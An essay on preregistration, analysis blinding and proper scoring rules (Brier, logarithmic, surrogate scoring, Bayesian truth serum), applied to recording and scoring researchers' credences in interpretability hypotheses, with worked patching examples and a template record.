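*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) adapts preregistration to machine learning by splitting it into two stages. Before training a model, researchers write down the question, the data, the measure of success and the simpler methods they will compare it with. They can then try different models. Before testing the chosen one on data they set aside, they record its details and any changes to the original plan.

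Choosing the measure in advance matters because a different measure can turn a failure into a success. In an example from Hofman and colleagues, a model can predict with almost 100% accuracy whether a social media post will get at least ten shares, because very few posts do. When the task is to predict the number of shares, the model explains only about 35% of the variation. A probe for a rare feature can likewise look accurate because the feature is usually absent.

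The team watched six doctoral students use the two-stage form to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several needed reminders to commit to a choice, and would otherwise probably have tried more than one approach and kept whichever looked best. All but one saw benefits in the form. But when asked what they would do about a disappointing test result, three described adjusting the model and reusing the test data, which would defeat the form's purpose.

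Committing to a plan also had a drawback. One student came to think a different way of filling in missing answers would be better, but kept the original method because it was in the plan. The form allowed changes as long as the student reported them, so this was partly a misunderstanding. Another student worried that preregistration would limit creativity. With only six students and no comparison group, the trial can show how people use such a form but not whether it leads to better research.

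One of the six students had earlier found something important about how transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) behave, and worried that this form would have made the work impossible. The student then realised that the work had been exploratory, so there would have been nothing to preregister. The student also suggested writing down unexpected patterns before opening the test data, then checking whether they appeared there too. This would suit interpretability well, because a team could explore freely on half of its prompts, write down what it thinks it has found, with a probability for each claim, and check those claims on the other half.

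*Analysis blinding* leaves researchers even more freedom. As Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen (2025) explain in *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration*, a colleague first alters the data to hide the effect of interest, usually by shuffling the outcomes. The analyst develops the whole analysis on the altered data and commits to it before receiving the real data.

If a team had measured the effect of patching each of 200 attention heads, a colleague could shuffle the effects among the heads. The analyst could still spot failed runs, fix her code and decide what counts as a large effect, but she couldn't see whether her favourite head stood out. This blinding guards against what Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen call biased debugging, where people look harder for mistakes when they dislike a result. They report that plans made this way needed fewer later changes than preregistered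 ones. But blinding doesn't help with a first look at a network, because the researcher is trying to find out which heads stand out.

### Separating the number from the hypothesis

None of these experiments shows how adding a probability to a hypothesis affects exploration. O'Brien compared people who had named a suspect with people who hadn't, and Yanai and Lercher compared students with and without hypotheses. Neither study compared people who only stated a hypothesis with people who stated the same hypothesis and gave it a probability.

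The closest evidence is the experiment by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, in which officials gave more extreme answers when they used percentages than when they used words. But the officials didn't go on to investigate anything, so the experiment can't show whether stating a percentage would have changed what they looked for.

Stating a probability could help or harm exploration. Writing "70%" might remind a researcher that she expects to be wrong three times in ten and should think about how. But she might also feel more obliged to defend "70%" than "probably".

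An interpretability team could test whether committing to a prediction helps or harms exploration by training small networks whose mechanisms it knows and choosing ones in which the obvious explanation is wrong. Three groups of researchers would see the same early evidence. One group would then write down nothing, another a hypothesis, and the third a hypothesis with a credence. The team would record which experiments each group chose next and how many researchers found the real mechanism.

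Finding enough people would be difficult. If adding a credence raised the share who found the mechanism from 50% to 60%, the team would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Having each person study several networks would reduce that number, but participants might learn from the first one or two to distrust the obvious explanation, whatever they had written down.

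## How to score a credence in a mechanism

To score a credence, a researcher needs a formula and a rule for deciding whether the claim was true. Statisticians worked out good formulas decades ago. Deciding whether a proposed mechanism is the true one is much harder, and for some claims nobody may ever find out.

### Proper and improper scores

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier complained that forecasters often found it easier to work out how a forecast would affect their score than to analyse the weather. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to misreport their beliefs.

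The Brier score does this, and the proof is short. Suppose a researcher believes a claim with probability q but reports p. Her score will be (1 − p)² if the claim is true and p² if it is false, so she expects

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on what she reports, and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q. If she believes 70%, she expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 90% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score like this *strictly proper* because only the honest report gives the best expected result.

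The absolute difference between the credence and the outcome is an improper score. Someone whose credence is 70% expects a difference of 0.42 if she reports 70% but only 0.30 if she reports 100%, so she has a reason to claim certainty. Casper's formula for Anthropic's paper would also be improper if it were used to score forecasters.

Comparing people who answered different questions is also risky, because one set may be easier. A common remedy is a *skill score*, which measures how much someone improved on a simple reference forecast such as the base rate. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, meaning that people can sometimes improve their expected score by misreporting their credence, although for the Brier score this benefit becomes negligible as independent forecasts accumulate. An interpretability team can avoid needing a skill score by having everyone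 answer the same questions.

The main alternative to the Brier score is the *logarithmic score*, which is also strictly proper. Written as a penalty, it is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

| Credence in a claim that turns out true | Brier score | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
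| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

The Brier score barely distinguishes a credence of 1% from one of 0.1%, while under the logarithmic score, assigning 0% to a single claim that turns out to be true makes a forecaster's average penalty infinite. Differences in total logarithmic penalty also correspond to likelihood ratios. If one person's total is 2.3 lower than another's on the same independent claims, using natural logs, the outcomes were about ten times as probable under the first person's credences as under the second's.

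The Brier score is the safer default for scoring credences in mechanisms. A bug in a patching script can make a false claim look true, and one such mistake shouldn't outweigh years of good forecasts, as it can under the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score is a useful second check on anyone who often gives probabilities below 5% or above 95%.

### Separating calibration from discrimination

Murphy's formula expresses the Brier score as uncertainty plus miscalibration minus discrimination (which Murphy called resolution). A researcher can compute these terms from just a record of credences and outcomes. Suppose she has made N predictions using a few fixed levels of credence. At level k, she gave nₖ claims the credence Pₖ, and a share fₖ of them came true. Of all N predictions, a share f came true.

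- Miscalibration = Σ (nₖ/N)(Pₖ − fₖ)²
- Discrimination = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − f)²
- Uncertainty = f(1 − f)

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the three terms of the decomposition can be computed by scoring three lists of forecasts. Suppose the researcher gives 90% to each of 20 patching claims, 14 of which come true, and 50% to each of 20 others, 6 of which come true.

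1. Her own credences score 0.25.
2. If she replaces them with the actual frequencies, 70% and 30%, the score is 0.21.
3. If she replaces them all with the overall frequency, 50%, the score is 0.25.

Her miscalibration is the first score minus the second, or 0.04. Her discrimination is the third minus the second, also 0.04. She could have scored 0.21 by lowering every credence by 20 points, even though her actual credences seem to do no better than a coin flip.

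The method fails if she gives each claim a different number, such as 61%, 62% and 64%. Each level then contains one claim, so its frequency is either 0% or 100%. The second list therefore scores a perfect 0, and her discrimination looks as high as possible even if she guessed. This is another reason to use only a few levels. Siegert also mentions fitting a smooth correction curve, which avoids giving each number its own frequency.

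Siegert adds that the overall frequency is often too weak a reference. For patching claims, a simple rule would be stronger, such as giving 80% to the components with the largest effects on the first twenty prompts and 20% to the rest. If a researcher can't beat that rule, her theories about the network aren't yet helping her predict it.

### Deciding whether the claim was true

All these formulas need an outcome, which somebody has to supply. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a claim that people can use to debug a model needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervening on it and clear criteria for success. The paper finds that many current mechanistic interpretations don't meet these requirements.

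The best rule for scoring a credence in a mechanism is usually a named experiment with a threshold. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that when a claim misses a numerical bar set before the analysis, nobody can quietly replace it with a weaker claim. The researcher also has to name the method used to disable parts of the model, because it affects what a proposed circuit has to do to pass. In a standard test sentence, Mary and John go to a shop, where John gives a bag to someone, and the model should answer "Mary". Researchers disable everything outside the circuit, either by setting the other activations to zero or by replacing them with averages over similar prompts, and check whether the model still gives the right name. The averages still carry the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose which name, while with zeros it also has to determine that a name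 is needed.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that circuits' scores are highly sensitive to how activations are ablated, and that often no choice is clearly correct. A circuit might therefore pass an 80% threshold when activations are replaced with averages but fail it when they are replaced with zeros. Attribution patching, which estimates the effects of many patches without running each one, can also mislead. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* reports that near the end of training, attribution patching's estimates were negatively correlated with the measured effects.

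A well-specified experiment can still succeed when the hypothesis is false. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a known illusion in which patching part of the activations changes the model's answer through a normally dormant pathway. It also warns that the best score in a search through many candidate circuits is partly luck. The simplest protection is to choose the circuit before testing it on a set number of new prompts. A researcher who keeps adding prompts until the circuit passes needs statistics that account for repeated testing, such as those the paper develops.

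When no single experiment can settle a claim, a researcher can predict whether the published literature will support it on a fixed date. The date makes the forecast scorable, but later work may change the answer. Someone checking at the end of 2022 might well have accepted the claim about induction heads and in-context learning that Yin and Steinhardt's experiments later put in doubt. Often nobody will have studied the claim by the chosen date. The resolution rule should treat such claims as unresolved, because counting them as false would penalize people for believing true but neglected hypotheses.

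A panel of judges can weigh evidence that no threshold covers. The panel could use the checklist in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), which covers whether the circuit is sufficient, necessary and small, and whether the result beats a null baseline and holds on new data and with different random seeds. The paper gives the checklist to an automated tool, with instructions to mark an item as false if the evidence is missing or unclear. That is sensible for an audit, but it would make a poor resolution rule by itself, because a true hypothesis with an incomplete or unclear write-up would fail. Judges may also share the researcher's assumptions, so they should at least decide separately and without seeing her credence, and the team should record how often they agree.

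When researchers judge their own claims, their scores can depend heavily on how they count the debatable ones, even if they are honest. Suppose a researcher gave 80% to each of twenty claims, of which twelve are clearly true, four are clearly false and four are debatable. If she counts the debatable ones as true, she is perfectly calibrated and her Brier score is 0.16. If a stricter colleague counts them as false, only 60% of the claims came true and her score is 0.28, worse than the 0.25 she would get by answering 50% every time.

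The last option is to measure how well the explanation fits instead of asking whether it is true. A researcher might assign a probability of 90% to a fit above 60%, 70% to a fit above 80% and 30% to a fit above 90%. If the measured fit is 84%, the first two claims are true and the third is false, and her average Brier score is 0.063. The *continuous ranked probability score*, which Gneiting and Raftery recommend for forecasts of quantities, extends this to every possible threshold. Scoring the fit works for explanations that are only roughly true. However, the fit depends on how researchers disable the rest of the network, and a rival explanation may fit just as well.

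### A worked example

Suppose a language model reads "The red box holds a coin, the blue box holds a key and the green box holds a ring. The red box holds a" and answers "coin". After some exploration, a researcher suspects that after layer 10 the activations at the last word carry the colour from the unfinished sentence, and that later layers use this colour to look up the object. This hypothesis has the three parts that *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) requires of a good one: what the component computes, which words it works on and what it contributes downstream.

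To test it, she writes a second prompt with other objects in a different order: "The green box holds a hat, the red box holds a cup and the blue box holds a pen. The blue box holds a". She will copy the activations after layer 10 at the last word of this second prompt into the first prompt. Each hypothesis predicts a different answer.

| What the activations carry | Credence | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
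| The colour (blue) | 40% | Key |
| The box's place in the list (third) | 25% | Ring |
| The object itself | 10% | Pen |
| None of these | 25% | Anything else, or a mixture |

She decides that a hypothesis wins if the model gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts on at least 70% of 200 new prompt pairs. If no hypothesis reaches 70%, "none of these" wins. A colleague will run the test.

Suppose the model gives the answer predicted by the colour hypothesis on 156 of the 200 pairs, or 78%. The multi-option Brier score adds up the squared errors for all four options:

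(0.40 − 1)² + 0.25² + 0.10² + 0.25² = 0.495

This is Brier's original formula, which runs from 0 to 2. Giving 25% to every option would have scored 0.75, so she did better than someone with no opinion. She shouldn't average the result with scores for yes-or-no claims, because the original formula gives twice the usual score when there are two options. She has scored only her forecast of the test, and she shouldn't now treat the colour hypothesis as certain, because a dormant pathway could have produced the same answers.

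Now suppose instead that the patch does almost nothing, and the model keeps its original answer on 170 of the 200 pairs. Further experiments show that later layers take the colour directly from the word "red" in the question, without going through the last word. An unlisted mechanism has won, and her score is

0.40² + 0.25² + 0.10² + (0.25 − 1)² = 0.795

She hypothesised that the last word carried the colour, and it doesn't. She may feel that she was right, because the model does look up the object by colour, but she should accept the score and record the revised hypothesis as a new claim.

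Her logarithmic penalty is 0.92 in the first case and 1.39 in the second. Someone with 25% on every option would also get 1.39, because this penalty depends only on the probability given to the correct option. Her Brier score in the second case is slightly worse than that person's because it also penalises her for putting 40% on one wrong option.

If she had left out "none of these" and scaled the other three credences up to 100%, her Brier score would have been 0.35 in the first case and 1.41 in the second, where her logarithmic penalty would also have been infinite. Under her actual credences, her expected Brier score was 0.71 with "none of these" included and 0.79 without it.

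### How little a short record shows

One score says almost nothing about a forecaster, and even a few dozen say less than people tend to think. Suppose a researcher gives many claims 70%, but only 60% of such claims are true. If 70% were right, the share of n independent claims that came true would have a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / n). For the ten-point gap to equal two standard errors, she needs

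n = 4 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.1² = 84

With 84 claims, she has only about an even chance of noticing the problem, because the observed share will be above 60% about half the time. She needs nearly 180 claims for an 80% chance. Those counts are for the 70% level alone, so checking several levels takes several times as many.

Predictions from the same project are also not independent, since one wrong assumption about a model can make many of them fail. Suppose the 84 predictions come from 12 projects with seven in each, and outcomes within a project have a correlation of 0.3. They then provide only as much information as 84 / (1 + 6 × 0.3) = 30 independent predictions. A researcher should label each prediction with its project and be wary of any conclusion that depends on one or two projects.

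A short record can still reveal gross overconfidence. Someone might give 95% to each of ten unrelated claims and find that four are false. If 95% were right, four or more would be false only about once in a thousand such sets of ten.

### Claims that nobody resolves

A laboratory could easily record 200 credences in mechanisms but have time to investigate only ten. The SCORE project had the same problem with about 3,000 claims from the social and behavioural sciences. In *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?*, Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2020) expected replications to cover only about 5% of them. If a bet pays only when someone tests the claim, people may ignore claims they think nobody will test.

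*Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a solution called a *decision market*. The organisers choose which claims to test at random, giving every claim some chance, and divide the payoffs by that chance. If a claim has a 5% chance of being tested, a correct bet on it pays twenty times as much, so on average each claim is worth as much effort as if it were sure to be tested. *Estimating credibility of science claims* (Gordon, 2021) describes how this worked in SCORE. Both "yes" and "no" shares were worth nothing unless another team directly replicated the claim, and the people running the markets didn't know which claims that team would choose. They expected about ten results from each monthly round of 300 claims and planned prizes of about $900 for each result.

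An interpretability team can use the same idea without a market. It could choose ten of its 200 claims at random, investigate them thoroughly and score only those. Their average score would be a noisy but unbiased estimate of the average for all 200. If the team instead investigated the ten most promising claims, it would learn little about its other credences. It can still give important claims a higher chance of selection, as long as it gives their scores less weight.

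A team can also score a forecast against an easy but imperfect test instead of the truth, if it knows how often the test is wrong. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, correct the score for the test's errors. Let T be the forecaster's Brier score if the claim is true and F the score if it is false. Let a be the share of false claims that pass the test and b the share of true claims that fail it.

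- If the claim passes, her score is [(1 − a)T − bF] / (1 − a − b).
- If it fails, her score is [(1 − b)F − aT] / (1 − a − b).

Suppose she gave a claim 80%, so T is 0.04 and F is 0.64, and the test passes 10% of false claims and fails 20% of true ones. She scores −0.13 if the claim passes and 0.73 if it fails. If the claim is true, it passes 80% of the time and her average score is 0.04, which equals T, even though one of the two scores is negative. With a worse test, where a and b are both 40%, the two scores would be −1.16 and 1.84, so she would need many more claims to get a reliable average. An interpretability team could estimate the error rates on small networks whose mechanisms it knows, though the rates may be different in a language model.

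When there is no test either, Liu and Chen use a randomly chosen colleague's report as the stand-in. They estimate how often colleagues are wrong from how often one, two and three of them call the same claim true. They also need to know whether most of the claims are true, because otherwise honest reports would look the same as reports in which everyone said the opposite of what they believed. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes a simpler method, *proxy scoring*, which scores each forecast against the average of other people's forecasts after moving that average closer to 0% or 100%.

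SCORE used surrogate scoring for its surveys because participants would lose interest waiting for the replications. Each month, the top four participants for each batch of ten claims won $80, $40, $20 and $20. SCORE awarded the prizes after that month's market had closed, so that nobody could use the survey results when trading.

*Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose a team asks fifty researchers whether an attention head copies names, and what share of the others will say yes. If 40% say yes and the average prediction was 25%, each researcher who said yes scores ln(0.40 / 0.25) = 0.47, and each who said no scores ln(0.60 / 0.75) = −0.22, although most researchers said no. Everyone also earns points for predicting the shares accurately.

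This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who believes the head copies names will usually expect more "yes" answers than her colleagues do, so she expects "yes" to be surprisingly common. The argument assumes that there are many respondents, that the others answer honestly, and that everyone started from the same background beliefs. The blog post *Surprising Popularity* points out that, unlike a prediction market, the method doesn't require anyone to learn the truth later. It can therefore be used for almost any question, but it has no way to correct a mistake that everyone shares.

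The main objection to any scoring based on colleagues' opinions is that colleagues can make the same mistakes. Liu and Chen assume that people's errors are independent given the truth, but interpretability researchers use the same tools and read the same papers, so their errors are often correlated. Suppose nine of ten researchers give a false mechanism 90% because they trust the same probe, and the tenth gives it 20%. The true Brier scores are 0.81 for each of the nine and 0.04 for the dissenter. If the majority's opinion stands in for the truth, the scores become 0.01 and 0.64. Estimating error rates from agreement makes this worse, because nine people making the same mistake look very reliable. Bayesian truth serum can reward a minority, but only if people underestimated how large it would be.

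Liu and colleagues acknowledge that, without the replication results, they can't say much about whether surrogate scoring found the real experts. Its estimates correlated strongly with market prices, which encouraged them, but this is weak reassurance because estimates can correlate with prices and still be consistently too low or too high. Before SCORE's main rounds, participants forecast 12 replication rates, including one for the whole project. An average that favoured people with good surrogate scores correlated at 0.96 with market prices, yet it put the overall rate at 31%, while the market put it at 47% and a plain average of the survey answers at 49%. Twelve questions are very few for estimating anyone's error rates, so surrogate scoring may do better with hundreds. Still, a team should use these methods to encourage careful answers, and rely on randomly chosen checks to measure calibration.

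### A record to keep

A useful record fits in a short table, which the researcher fills in before the test. For the boxes, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and project | 3 March, boxes |
| Evidence so far | Attention patterns on 20 prompts, no patching |
| Claim | After layer 10, the last word carries the colour, and later layers use it to look up the object |
| Credences | Colour 40%, place 25%, object 10%, none of these 25% |
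| How it might be wrong | Later layers may get the colour from another word |
| Test | Copy the last word's activations after layer 10 between 200 new pairs of prompts |
| Rule | An option wins at 70%, otherwise "none of these" |
| Void if | The unpatched model gets more than 10% of the prompts wrong |
| Judge and deadline | A colleague, by 17 March |
| Result and score | Colour wins with 78%, score 0.495 |

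Quick yes-or-no predictions don't need most of these fields. Fatebook, a free website for tracking predictions, stores a question, a probability and a date for checking the answer, and shows people their calibration once they have entered enough outcomes. A researcher could use it for the dozens of small patching results she expects in a week, and reserve the full table for the few hypotheses that other people will rely on. A spreadsheet also works if it keeps a dated history, so that nobody can change a credence after seeing the result.
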